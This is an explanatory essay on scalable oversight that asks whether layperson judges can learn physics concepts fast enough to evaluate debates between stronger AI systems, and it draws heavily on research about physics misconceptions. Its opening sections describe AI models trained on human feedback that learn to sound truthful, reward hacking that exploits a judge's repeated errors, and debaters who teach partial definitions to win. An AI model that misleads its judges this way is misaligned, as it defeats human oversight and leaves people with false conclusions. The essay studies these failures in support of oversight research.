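# Can layperson judges learn new concepts fast enough to evaluate superhuman reasoning?

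## Why does oversight of a stronger AI depend on what the judge can understand?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that develops methods for supervising AI systems on tasks the human supervisor cannot check unaided. In several of these methods, AI systems argue, explain or answer questions, and a human judge decides which answer is better. The judge is often a layperson, meaning someone without training in the question's field. These methods therefore assume that a judge can follow an expert's reasoning well enough, in the minutes or hours available, to tell good reasoning from bad.

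*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their research at the AI company OpenAI in late 2019, illustrates the difficulty with a hired physicist. A client pays the physicist to answer physics questions, and the pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. They point out that this arrangement rewards lazy and incorrect answers. For example, one of their questions is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. But the physicist could write that the bubble takes up room in the water, that this room disappears when the ice melts, and that the level must therefore fall. This wrong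 answer is shorter and easy to picture, and a layperson who does not distinguish weight from volume has no reason to pay less for it.

Getting the answer right takes the physicist effort, and that effort earns money only where the layperson can see the difference it makes. A physicist who repeats whatever earned a bonus last time will drift towards answers that please the layperson, even without intending to cheat.

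Developers train many AI systems in much the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training adjusts the first model until its outputs score highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful rather than be truthful. Barnes and colleagues describe a simulated agent that learned the wrong movement in three dimensions because the movement looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human evaluator. Here too, a system can mislead people without intending to. Irving and Askell (2019) note in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people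 call best.

Training can exploit a judge's systematic errors. Occasional slips do little harm, since they tend to cancel out over thousands of judgements, but when training exploits a repeated error, the score keeps rising while the work gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect the same problem with slightly superhuman AI, because people who cannot evaluate its outputs will make mistakes that training then exploits. A missing concept is a likely source of systematic errors. For example, a layperson who confuses weight with volume will do so again on the next question about floating bodies.

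Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that AI systems increasingly exceed human performance in competition mathematics and coding, and that people who give feedback in such domains can no longer evaluate whether the outputs are correct, helpful or safe.

### Debate, consultancy and recursive explanation

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by what a human can contribute to the training. People can demonstrate some tasks for the machine to copy. Other tasks are beyond them, but they can recognise a good performance, such as a backflip by a robot that moves in an unfamiliar way. On harder questions, a person can read the answer and its explanation and still not know whether the answer is right. Someone then has to point out the flaws, which may themselves be too subtle for the person to assess. The *Cognitive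 Science* agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the idea behind oversight methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

Debate is a procedure in which two equally capable experts or AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge. In a debate about the ice cube, one system argues that the water level stays the same, the other argues that it falls, and the layperson picks the winner. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win will learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie.

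They also give the idea a formal shape. Let *q* be the question, *x* the first debater's answer, *y* the second debater's reply, and *H* the judge, who returns 1 to accept the answer and 0 to reject it. The first debater can win a two-step debate if

∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if some answer exists that the judge still accepts after every possible reply. Longer debates add further alternating moves in front of *H*. The debaters may be far cleverer than the judge, since the search for the best *x* and the best *y* is their work. But the formula holds for whatever *H* accepts, true or false. If the judge cannot recognise a good refutation as a refutation, a false answer can satisfy it.

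In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline, one adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and nobody argues against it. In the ice cube example, a single system tells the layperson that the level falls and answers the layperson's questions. Michael and colleagues assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time. They intend consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) remark in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that it also resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, in which one person questions one model and then decides whether to believe it.

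Recursive explanation supports a claim with simpler claims, and those with simpler ones, until the judge can assess each one directly. For example, the claim "the level stays the same" rests on "the cube pushes aside its own weight of water" and "the air weighs almost nothing", and a judge who doubts either one can ask what supports it. One version is amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Debate can use the same tree of claims but show the judge only the disputed branch, so a short debate can in principle settle a question whose full justification is very long.

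Splitting an argument makes each piece shorter, but whether each piece is also easier to understand depends on what the judge already knows. For example, "The upward force equals the weight of the displaced water" is a short statement, but its shortness does little to help a judge who has no clear idea of force.

### Testing the methods on non-experts

Researchers can't easily test whether such a method works on superhuman reasoning, because nobody has the correct answers to check against. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a way around this called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task that an AI model does better than one group of people but worse than another, then asks the less capable group to get expert-quality work out of the model. In one of Cotra's examples, physics experts first train a model to answer long questions in their field. People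 who know very little physics then try to reach the same standard without the experts' help. The aids Cotra suggests include models that explain technical terms, dividing the problem among many people, and simpler explanations that connect to what the overseers already understand.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules in more detail. The non-experts may use the model however they like but may take no help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand. The experts grade the result only once the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded. The design therefore tests both how good the outcome is and whether the non-experts' confidence in it was justified. If they were confident and wrong, the experts catch the mistake before it does damage outside the laboratory. The eventual aim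 is a method reliable enough to work on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

If a method lifts laypeople to expert performance, then by analogy the same method might let experts reliably supervise systems more capable than they are. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls success with laypeople evidence for this. The evidence is limited, because a layperson learning physics concepts can draw on textbooks, worked problems and generations of teachers who know where students go wrong, and none of these exist for a concept that a machine has only just formed.

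### Information gaps and concept gaps

What such a test shows depends largely on what the layperson lacks. In an information gap, the expert has facts or a text that the judge has not seen but would understand. Michael and colleagues tested this kind of gap with debaters who had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and who could reveal short quotations from it. Once a judge sees the sentence in which a character locks the door, the judge knows that the door is locked. The researchers had to discourage long debates with a small penalty on the judge's score, because debaters with unlimited space could quote the entire story and close the gap.

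In a concept gap, the expert reasons with ideas the judge does not yet have. Entropy is a good example. In Ludwig Boltzmann's formula,

*S* = *k* ln *W*,

In the equation *S* = *k* ln *W*, *S* is the entropy of a system, *k* is a constant, and *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements of its particles that look the same from outside. Suppose a gas of *N* molecules spreads into an adjoining empty container of equal size. Each molecule has twice as much room, so *W* grows by a factor of 2^*N* and the entropy rises by *Nk* ln 2, although no energy has entered.

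The expert can say all of that in a short paragraph without hiding anything. Yet a judge meeting the idea for the first time may well replace it with a familiar word, such as "disorder". That word works for the spreading gas but fails for a tray of water in a freezer. Ice looks more orderly than water, so a judge who has learned that disorder always increases should conclude that water cannot freeze by itself. But freezing releases heat, which raises the entropy of the surroundings by more than the water loses. Repeating the definition won't correct the judge's mistake, because the judge has to learn which system to consider and what to count in it.

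Experiments on debate have mostly studied the easier kind of gap, in which the debater knows more than the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed this as a substitute because they wanted to imitate an AI that thinks better than the judge, and no such system existed yet. Later work has moved away from giving the debater a text hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) adds mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the debater has no such text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also gives the debaters no privileged access to the answer, and uses a debater model that is more capable overall than its judges. But a capability gap need not be a concept gap. The stronger party may calculate faster, remember more or write more persuasively, all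 with ideas the judge already has. Barnes and colleagues, unusually, chose physics puzzles partly because they required concepts that were unfamiliar and confusing to the judge.

### What a judge can do with an unfamiliar concept

When a step in an argument depends on entropy, a judge can learn the concept, check the argument without learning it, or defer to the expert.

Learning the concept is the judge's most demanding option but also the most useful, because a judge who understands it can notice misuse that no opponent has pointed out. Learning also takes time away from judging, and the teacher may be one of the debaters. A debater defending a false answer has a strong incentive to teach only a partial definition, such as entropy as "disorder".

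Checking relies on the form of the argument or on tests that the judge can carry out. If an adviser says that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, that this box is an isolated system, and that its entropy fell this morning, a judge who doesn't know what entropy is can still reject the set of claims as inconsistent. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone who doubts a conference schedule can pick one of its *J* requirements at random and check it against the records. A schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI system says in its defence. There is a serious case that judges can evaluate a lot with such checks, but the checks are weakest where an argument applies a general rule to a particular case. The claim "The water in the freezer is an isolated system" has no flaw in its logical form, so the judge needs some physics to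 see that it is false.

The remaining option is to defer. A layperson can judge an expert's message by its tone, confidence or crispness, and UK AISI lists as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models. But rewarding an AI for such signals recreates the problem of the physicist who earns more for better-looking answers. Refusing to defer also has a downside. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particular way to build a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and wait for the consequences, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

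A real judge will probably mix all of these within one explanation, learning some terms and taking some steps on trust. The mixture is only as safe as its least safe part, because one false step taken on trust can lead the judge to a false conclusion.

Irving and colleagues treat how well people can judge debates as an empirical question. They add that it matters how a debate fails, because a successful lie could be disastrous, while an honest admission of ignorance does no harm. Irving and Askell's intuition is that debate would correct a judge's weaknesses if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and magnify them if it is below. They allow that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

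Whether a judge can learn a new concept fast enough probably depends on the time available and on the concept itself. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. Ten minutes is enough to learn a definition but short for a course on buoyancy. Some concepts also conflict with what the judge already believes. Someone can learn that a parsec is about 3.26 light-years without giving up any belief, but someone who thinks a moving object needs a continuing push must give up that belief before Newton's laws make sense.

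Whether judges appear to learn new concepts fast enough will also depend on how researchers test their understanding. A judge may say that an explanation was clear, repeat it correctly, and then fail on a problem that uses the same concept but looks different. A single verdict is also weak evidence of understanding, because a judge who understood nothing would still choose correctly between two answers half the time.

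## What does it take to learn a physics concept, and how is it tested?

When someone throws a ball straight up, which forces act on it after it leaves the hand? A physicist who ignores air resistance answers that only gravity does, and that it pulls the ball down throughout its flight. Many other people believe that the hand also puts an upward force into the ball. They think this force gradually fades until it balances gravity at the highest point, and then gravity takes over. In *A History of Conceptual Change Research*, diSessa (2014) describes this answer as widespread and cogent-sounding. In *Cognitive science and science education*, Carey (1986) poses the same problem with a tossed coin and expects some readers who have studied physics to share the novices' intuitions.

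The belief that a fading upward force acts on a thrown ball is a misconception, a stable wrong idea that people hold before instruction. A debater could easily defend it to a layperson. It fits the feeling of throwing something, and anyone who believes it will correctly expect the ball to rise, slow down, stop and fall, so watching more throws won't correct it.

### What the learner has to give up

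Suppose the ball leaves the hand at 20 metres per second, and gravity changes its velocity by 10 metres per second every second (the real figure is about 9.8). Newton's second law relates the total force *F* on an object to its mass *m* and its acceleration *a*, the rate at which its velocity changes:

*F* = *ma*

If upwards counts as positive, the only force on the ball is −*mg*, where *g* is 10. The acceleration is therefore −*g* throughout, and the velocity after *t* seconds is

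*v* = 20 − 10*t*.

The ball is rising at 10 metres per second after one second, is motionless for an instant after two, and is falling at 10 metres per second after three. It rises without any upward force because it already had an upward velocity when it left the hand, and gravity takes two seconds to reduce that velocity to zero.

A learner therefore has to give up the idea that motion needs a force in the direction of the motion, and learn instead that force changes velocity and that velocity stays constant when no force acts. The learner also has to separate velocity from acceleration, which people don't distinguish in everyday speech. At the top of the throw, the velocity is zero, but the acceleration is still 10 metres per second every second, downwards.

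An obvious argument against the two-force account only works on someone who already has part of the new concept. If the forces on the ball balanced when it was motionless at the top, it would hang in the air. A physicist finds this decisive. But someone who thinks that force produces speed expects balanced forces to give a speed of zero, which is what the ball has at the top.

diSessa reports a distinction of Carey's that helps here. Changing a belief is fairly easy, but changing the concepts that make up the belief is hard. "Only one force acts on the ball" is a short sentence that anyone can accept on authority. A person who still thinks of force as whatever keeps things moving will either find it absurd or quietly reinterpret it. Researchers use the term conceptual change for learning that reorganises existing ideas and does not merely add facts to them.

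### Why the change is slow

According to diSessa, every theory of conceptual change assumes that such change takes a long time. The theories give different reasons, which matter for a judge who has ten minutes.

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, treat the learner as someone who changes ideas for good reasons, much as a scientist does. They argue that the learner must be dissatisfied with the old idea and must find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful, meaning that it leads to further questions and uses. In the case of the ball, the learner needs a puzzle that the idea of a fading force cannot solve, a clear idea of velocity that continues without a push, some reason to think the world could work that way, and other problems that the new idea helps solve.

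It is hard to make learners dissatisfied with the ideas they already hold. A learner who sees a puck glide across an air table with nothing pushing it can reply that the push is still inside the puck. Posner and colleagues found people defending their ideas in similar ways when they interviewed college students and physics instructors about special relativity, in which time and length depend on the observer's motion. One student had finished the course unit but still believed that time runs at one rate everywhere. She explained away the results by comparing time to potential energy, whose zero point physicists may choose freely. A tutor on the course accepted that moving rods measure shorter but thought this was a matter of perception. Posner and colleagues concluded that students change their ideas gradually and piecemeal, with false starts and frequent reversals. They doubted that an introductory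 course could do for relativity what four to six years of training does for a physicist. Their evidence comes from interviews, and diSessa thinks that rational theories of this kind get more respect than their evidence deserves.

Micheline Chi, whose work diSessa summarises, attributes the difficulty to people putting a concept in the wrong category. In everyday thinking, force is a kind of stuff that the hand puts into the ball and the ball uses up. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) compares this to a car that stores fuel. In Newton's physics, a force is an interaction between two objects, such as the Earth and the ball, so the hand's force on the ball ends when they lose contact. Chi suggests teaching the new category first, so that learners can then develop the revised concepts within it. If she is right, learning should be slow at first and faster later,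 and an explanation should establish what kind of thing a force is before discussing the ball.

Stella Vosniadou argues that children build a framework theory, a fairly coherent set of background assumptions about how the physical world works, and interpret later lessons through it. They can change a particular model fairly easily if the framework allows it, but the framework itself changes slowly. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) expect learners to pass through synthetic conceptions, which combine scientific information with the old framework. For example, a learner might accept that gravity acts on the ball all the way up but still believe in the fading force. That learner could agree with most of a correct explanation and still choose the wrong debater.

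diSessa himself holds that untrained people have no theory of motion to replace. They have hundreds or thousands of small intuitions, which he calls p-prims, and different situations bring out different ones. One p-prim is that more effort gives more result and more resistance gives less. It makes Ohm's law of electric circuits easy to learn, because the law has the same shape. Learning about the ball is slower, since the student has to bring many intuitions together and make them agree in many different situations. Some of these intuitions are worth keeping. What the hand really gives the ball is momentum, its mass times its velocity, and the "balance" at the top is a rough version of the conservation of energy. On this view the speed of learning should vary a great deal between concepts, depending on whether useful pieces are already there.

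### One theory or many pieces?

The disagreement between Vosniadou and diSessa extends across the field. Michael McCloskey's studies in the early 1980s did the most to establish the coherent view. He claimed that students arrive in physics classes with an articulate theory of motion that resembles medieval physics and competes with Newton's. If he is right, a learner cannot simply swap one concept for another, because related concepts support the old one.

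diSessa objects that researchers have rarely defined the coherence they claim to find. He notes that people's answers about motion shift with the wording of the question, and with whether they watch an event, draw it or act it out. Confronting and replacing wrong ideas one at a time also looks hopeless if there are hundreds of them. He is a leading advocate of the pieces view, so his history of the dispute is not neutral, though he grants that nobody thinks children are completely unsystematic. With two co-authors, diSessa (2004) tried to bring the argument closer to a conclusion by studying force, the concept his opponents had studied, with methods as close to theirs as possible. Ten years later he still called the data on coherence ambiguous and contested.

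Classroom success doesn't settle the dispute between the two camps either. diSessa observes that almost all the reported teaching methods work, that none is clearly superior, and that both camps recommend discussion, analogies and visual models.

The two views imply different patterns of error in a judge. A judge with a coherent wrong theory should make the same mistake about the ball, the coin and the puck, so a few questions would expose it. But a judge with loosely connected pieces of knowledge might be right about the ball and wrong about the puck, so a correct answer on the example used in the explanation would be little evidence that they understand the concept.

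### Old intuitions beside new concepts

Even successful learners may keep the old idea. In 2012 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 undergraduates to mark 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The students had taken more than three college-level mathematics and science courses, according to Bonar's *Science Fact or Fiction*. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "steel is denser than foam", and conflict on the other half, such as "ice is denser than water", which sounds true but is false. The students were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten fields tested, including mechanics. If learning had erased the old intuitions, those statements should have been no harder than the rest.

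*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) reports an earlier experiment with 65 students and gives response times for each field. On heat and temperature, students took about 3.6 seconds to judge statements that fit intuition and 4.2 seconds to judge those that conflict with it. In mechanics, which included the statement "a moving bullet loses force", the delay was only 0.15 seconds and was statistically significant only among correct answers. But accuracy in mechanics fell from 78 percent on intuitive statements to 50 percent on counterintuitive ones, the rate expected from guessing. Many of these students had probably never learned Newton's concept of force, so they knew little that conflicted with their intuition.

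In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (2016), Shtulman and Harrington gave the task to 104 younger and 48 older adults. The average delay was 0.36 seconds in the younger group and 0.69 seconds in the older one. Ten science professors were more accurate than the other older adults but still showed a delay of 0.46 seconds. Ten is a small sample, and most of the statements lay outside any one professor's speciality.

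Shtulman and Harrington read these delays as support for the coherent view, because the delays appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every field. Their argument is not decisive, since reusable pieces of the kind diSessa describes would also persist. In *Bundles of Contradiction*, Shtulman and Lombrozo propose that people add scientific concepts alongside their intuitive ones and keep both because both remain useful. They concede that slow answers are indirect evidence for this proposal.

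If they are right, a judge only has to overrule the idea of a fading force when it comes to mind, not get rid of it. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, found that a short lesson can help with that. They gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute tutorial on either living things or matter, which also addressed common misconceptions. Accuracy on new statements that conflict with intuition rose from 81 to 92 percent in the taught subject. The tutorial did not make the students faster, which suggests that they still had to overrule the old intuition. They had covered both subjects at school, so the tutorial mostly reminded them of something they knew. A judge who has never met the concept would have more to learn than they did.

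### How many new ideas fit into one explanation

Overruling an intuition and following an argument both take attention and draw on working memory, the mental store in which people hold the ideas they are currently using. Psychologists commonly put its capacity at around four items, though the number depends on the task and on what counts as an item.

An item can contain a lot if the person has practised it. A physicist sees a thrown ball as a case of free fall and recalls the force, the constant acceleration and the changing velocity as one item. A beginner has to hold four separate items: only gravity acts after release, force changes velocity, acceleration is the rate of that change, and acceleration can continue while velocity is zero. These fill the store, and the beginner must also remember the question and resist the feeling that something is pushing the ball upwards. An explanation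 that adds a fifth idea may displace one of the first four, even if every sentence in it is clear.

Recursive explanation helps with part of this problem, because the judge can consider one small claim at a time and look up the others in the written text. But the judge still has to hold related ideas in mind together at some point, because looking up a claim is different from seeing how it bears on the next one.

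Special relativity is an extreme case. It rests on two postulates: the laws of nature are the same for all observers in steady motion relative to one another, and light in a vacuum travels at the same speed however its source or the observer moves. According to Posner and colleagues, each postulate is easy enough to picture separately, but it is hard to imagine a world in which both hold, along with everything they imply about space and time. They warn that both students and teachers can mistake understanding the parts for understanding the whole. A judge who approves every step of a long argument may likewise mistake that for understanding the whole argument.

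With practice, people combine several ideas into one unit, which frees up space for more. The limit therefore restricts what a person can learn in one sitting much more than what they can learn eventually. But because of it, an expert cannot make up for a judge's lack of practice by talking faster or adding more detail.

### Wrong answers that look right

A test of whether someone has learned the concept has to offer the misconception as an option. Hestenes and colleagues built the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, on this principle. Each question asks about an everyday situation and requires no calculation. The student must choose between the Newtonian answer and wrong answers based on common sense. Hestenes and colleagues list 28 misconceptions and the wrong options that indicate each one.

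One question is about a ball thrown straight up. The correct option is that gravity, a constant downward force, is the only force acting on the ball. Three of the four wrong options include an upward force that weakens during the flight, and in one of these gravity also grows stronger as the ball falls. The fourth is that the ball comes down because that is its natural behaviour. A student who believes in the weakening upward force will find that belief among the options, reasonably worded, and will have little reason to consider the others.

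With five options per question, random guessing scores about 20 percent. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, notes that people with no grasp of Newton's ideas may score below that because the wrong options attract them so strongly. Similarly, if one debater defends gravity alone and the other defends the fading force, a judge who believes in the fading force may do worse than chance.

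Hestenes and colleagues report that most physics professors think the questions are too trivial to be informative until they see their own students' results. They also warn against concluding much from a single question, since a student can choose the right answer for a wrong reason and a competent student can make a mistake. Only a consistent pattern across many questions shows that someone thinks in Newtonian terms, and they put the threshold for this at a score of about 80 percent.

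### Recall, calculation and transfer

A student who has just heard that gravity is the only force on the ball can repeat this when asked about the ball, which is recall. Transfer is using a concept correctly on a problem unlike those used to teach it. For example, the student might be asked what horizontal force keeps a puck moving across perfectly smooth ice after the stick has left it. The answer is none, by the same reasoning as for the ball, but the question doesn't mention throwing, falling or gravity, so the student has to notice that the idea applies. As diSessa remarks, nobody would say that a student understood Newton's laws if the student thought of them only when prompted.

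People can recall a principle without being able to explain it. Hestenes and colleagues interviewed 16 graduate students about buoyancy, the subject of the ice cube puzzle that Barnes and colleagues gave to laypeople. Only two really understood the buoyant force. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, that the upward force equals the weight of the displaced fluid, but did not know that the force arises because pressure increases with depth.

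Posner and colleagues describe a similar contrast in how two people read an explanation of why a moving clock falls behind. A student new to relativity repeated it without hesitation, including the closing point that moving clocks run slow, but never compared it with her own earlier attempt at the problem. A physics instructor who had never taught relativity recalled the text less exactly, but he had been using it to sort out his own ideas. If both had been asked to repeat the explanation, the student would have scored higher. Asking a judge to restate an argument before ruling on it can likewise reward recall over thinking the argument through.

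Students can also calculate a correct answer without understanding the concept. A student who knows the formula *h* = *v*²/2*g* can put in 20 for the starting speed and 10 for *g* and find that a ball thrown upward rises 20 metres, without deciding which forces act on it. *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (Kim and Pak, 2002) reports on students who, by their own estimates, had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, with an average of about 1,500. They had little trouble with the formulas or the mathematics, but still showed many of the well-known misconceptions about mechanics. Those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better.

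The students' estimates of their own practice may be inaccurate, and a correlation cannot show what different exercises would have achieved. Still, the finding counts against the hope that a judge will learn a concept just by working through enough examples. The examples have to make the judge choose between the new idea and the old one, which most textbook problems don't do.

### Measuring how much a class has learned

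Classes start from different levels, so a final score alone does not show how much teaching has achieved. Researchers in physics education usually give the same test before and after a course and compute the normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

*g* = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here *pre* and *post* are the average scores in percent, and *g* no longer stands for gravity. A class that goes from 40 to 70 percent has gained 30 points out of a possible 60:

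*g* = (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 30/60 = 0.5

A class that goes from 80 to 90 percent also has a normalized gain of 0.5, although its score rose by only 10 points. Hake defended the measure with data from 62 courses. The raw gain in points tended to be smaller where students started with higher scores (correlation −0.49), but the normalized gain was almost unrelated to the starting score (correlation 0.02). This makes the normalized gain fairer for comparing a high school class with a university one.

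An average can hide large differences between people. Suppose every student in the first class started at 40 percent. The class average reaches 70 percent if everyone improves to 70, but also if half of them master the subject and the other half learn nothing. The normalized gain is 0.5 in both cases. In the second case, someone choosing a judge would need the individual scores to tell the students who mastered the subject from those who learned nothing. The formula also leaves out time, so a class that reaches 0.5 in a semester gets the same figure as one that reaches it in an afternoon.

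## How fast do people learn physics concepts?

Physics education researchers have measured learning over periods from a few minutes to more than a year. The shortest lessons they tested lasted about as long as the ten minutes Barnes and colleagues gave their judges.

### Ten-minute videos

*Saying the wrong thing* (Muller, Bewes and colleagues, 2008) tested how much first-year physics students at the University of Sydney learned about Newton's first and second laws from one short video. The students answered 26 multiple-choice questions online, watched one of four videos chosen at random, and answered the same questions again. Most of the questions came from the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a test similar to the Force Concept Inventory.

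All four videos contained the same correct physics and used the same three examples: a book pushed across a table, a juggling ball, and a toy car on a ramp. The plain version was a seven-minute lecture with diagrams, animations and demonstrations. An extended version added interesting but irrelevant material, such as advice that beginners should juggle scarves, and lasted just over 11 minutes. In the refutation version, which lasted nine and a half minutes, the speaker also stated common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong.

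The dialogue version was as long as the extended one. In it, a student voices the same misconceptions and a tutor questions them. For example, when the student says that a thrown ball has a fading upward force on it, the tutor asks whether a hand can push a ball that has already left it.

On average, students answered 1.77 more questions correctly after the plain video than before it, 2.41 more after the extended version, 4.41 more after the refutation and 4.77 more after the dialogue. The average gain was 0.79 standard deviations larger for the refutation than for the plain video, and 0.83 larger for the dialogue, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual gains varied. The extra minutes do not explain this, because the extended video was as long as the dialogue and did little better than the plain one. In *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia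 presentations*, Muller and Sharma (2007) also tried a video with worked numerical problems, but only the videos that discussed misconceptions seemed to improve learning.

People can therefore learn something about force in ten minutes, but most of these students were still far from mastering it. Half of those who saw the dialogue scored 16 or less out of 26 afterwards. The students with little earlier physics teaching, who most resemble laypeople, had a median score of 23 percent after the videos, or about six correct answers. They too gained significantly more from the refutation and the dialogue than from the plain lecture, but they started with very little knowledge.

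Even these modest gains may overstate what a judge would learn. The videos directly stated the answers to 12 of the 26 questions, while the other 14 required students to apply the laws to a new situation. Muller and colleagues combine both kinds of question in one score, so part of the gain may be recall. The students also took the second test straight after the video. The researchers analysed 364 of the 678 participants, excluding, among others, those who did not finish, rushed a test or watched more than one video. The four groups stayed similar in size, so the comparison between videos is probably fair, but it covers only students who sat through the whole lesson.

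Muller and Sharma also interviewed students, who reported that the video had presented the ideas they already held. In the book example, the narrator explains that the hand's push equals friction while the book moves at constant speed. Many students believe the push must be greater. They correctly remembered that it is greater when the book starts to move, but wrongly applied this to the steady motion that follows. A judge could likewise read a correct explanation and conclude that it supports the debater who is wrong.

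The students judged their own learning poorly. Their confidence rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale whichever video they watched, although they learned about twice as much from the refutation and the dialogue as from the other two. According to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015), students described the plain video as clear and easy to understand, and the dialogue as confusing.

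The success of the dialogue is encouraging for debate, since a judge in a debate also hears a wrong idea defended and then answered. In interviews for Muller, Sharma and Reimann's *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change* (2008), viewers of the dialogue saw themselves as similar to the student. They also seemed to work harder to understand the material when it raised misconceptions. But the student in the video isn't trying to win and gives up each wrong idea when the tutor exposes it, while a debater defending the fading force would reply to every objection. Muller and colleagues cite an earlier study of written refutations in which some readers found support for their misconceptions because the refutation was not direct enough.

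### A course followed day by day

*What happens between pre- and post-tests* (Heckler and Sayre, 2010) reports when students learned physics concepts during introductory courses at Ohio State University. Heckler and Sayre tested different students throughout each course, because tests only at the beginning and end would miss anything students learned in week three and lost by week five. Over five ten-week terms, 1,694 students, mainly future engineers, each spent an hour answering questions in the laboratory. The researchers chose the groups roughly at random and tested each student only once, so practice on the test could not raise the scores.

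The teaching was traditional, with three lectures a week, a discussion class and laboratory work that followed set instructions. Students also did weekly homework online and found out immediately whether each answer was right.

Heckler and Sayre tracked 126 questions. On about 70 percent of them, the share of correct answers did not change during the term, even while the class was studying the topic. On about 15 percent, the share rose and stayed higher until the end of the course, and on about 10 percent it rose and then fell. On the remaining 5 percent or so, it dropped when the class began a similar topic.

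Some questions were easy from the start, such as one about velocity and acceleration that 83 percent of students answered correctly, so the 70 percent figure does not mean that the teaching failed on that many concepts. Others stayed hard. One tested whether students believed that the total force on an object must point in the direction of its motion. Only 14 percent answered it correctly, and a term of mechanics made no difference.

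On one question about the electric field (the force per unit of charge at each point in space), correct answers rose from 9 to 54 percent and stayed there. On another, about the field near very large charged plates, most students wrongly believed at first that the field is stronger close to the plates. Fewer chose that answer while the class was studying fields, but by the end of the term most students chose it again. Heckler and Sayre suggest that the teaching may have displaced the misconception only temporarily.

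Homework probably caused the rises in scores, judging by their timing. On the 30th class day of one course, the lecturer worked through an example with the same combination of resistors as one of the test questions and gave a related demonstration. The students also had two weeks of laboratory sessions on circuits, but scores stayed flat until they jumped on day 38, the day before the deadline for homework that included a very similar problem. More than 60 percent of students did the relevant problems within two days of that deadline. The average score was 66 percent around the deadline and fell again within about a week.

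Heckler and Sayre attribute the rise to the homework and its immediate feedback, not to the lectures or laboratory work. The lecture may still have prepared students for the homework. The homework problem also closely resembled the test question, so some students may only have remembered a solution. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a judge would learn much from reading a clear explanation once and never having to use it.

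*Peaks and decays of student knowledge in an introductory E&M course* (Sayre and Heckler, 2009), an earlier report on one of these courses, describes an even shorter peak. The question was how a charged particle moves after release in a uniform electric field. On the day a related homework problem was due, all ten students who took the test answered correctly, compared with about half on nearby days. Sayre and Heckler calculated that such a result had about a 0.1 percent probability of occurring by chance. They tracked 12 questions over nine weeks, so one perfect day is less surprising than that figure suggests, but the homework deadline makes a real peak more likely than chance.

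### New ideas that disturb older ones

Sayre and Heckler also found that learning a concept could make students worse at using a similar one. The electric field has a strength and a direction at each point, whereas the electric potential is a single number at each point, with no direction. Suppose two equal positive charges *q* each lie at distance *r* from a point halfway between them. Their fields point in opposite directions there and cancel:

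*E* = *kq*/*r*² − *kq*/*r*² = 0

But their potentials add up, because neither has a direction that could cancel the other:

*V* = *kq*/*r* + *kq*/*r* = 2*kq*/*r*

Here *k* is a constant. When Sayre and Heckler asked students for the potential at this point, about 80 percent initially chose zero, which is the correct answer for the field.

Teaching about potential then caused the opposite mistake. Many students who had begun to treat the electric field correctly, as having a direction, stopped doing so when the class studied potential. They recovered when the class moved on to magnetic fields, which also have a direction. Heckler and Sayre report that in the larger data set, 61 percent of answers to a question about the electric field were correct while the class studied fields, and 46 percent while it studied potential. On a question about potential, 59 percent were correct during lessons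 on potential and 43 percent during lessons on fields.

A judge who has just learned one concept may apply it less well after hearing about a similar one, even if both explanations are correct. Psychologists call this interference, and it could matter in a long explanation that introduces several unfamiliar ideas.

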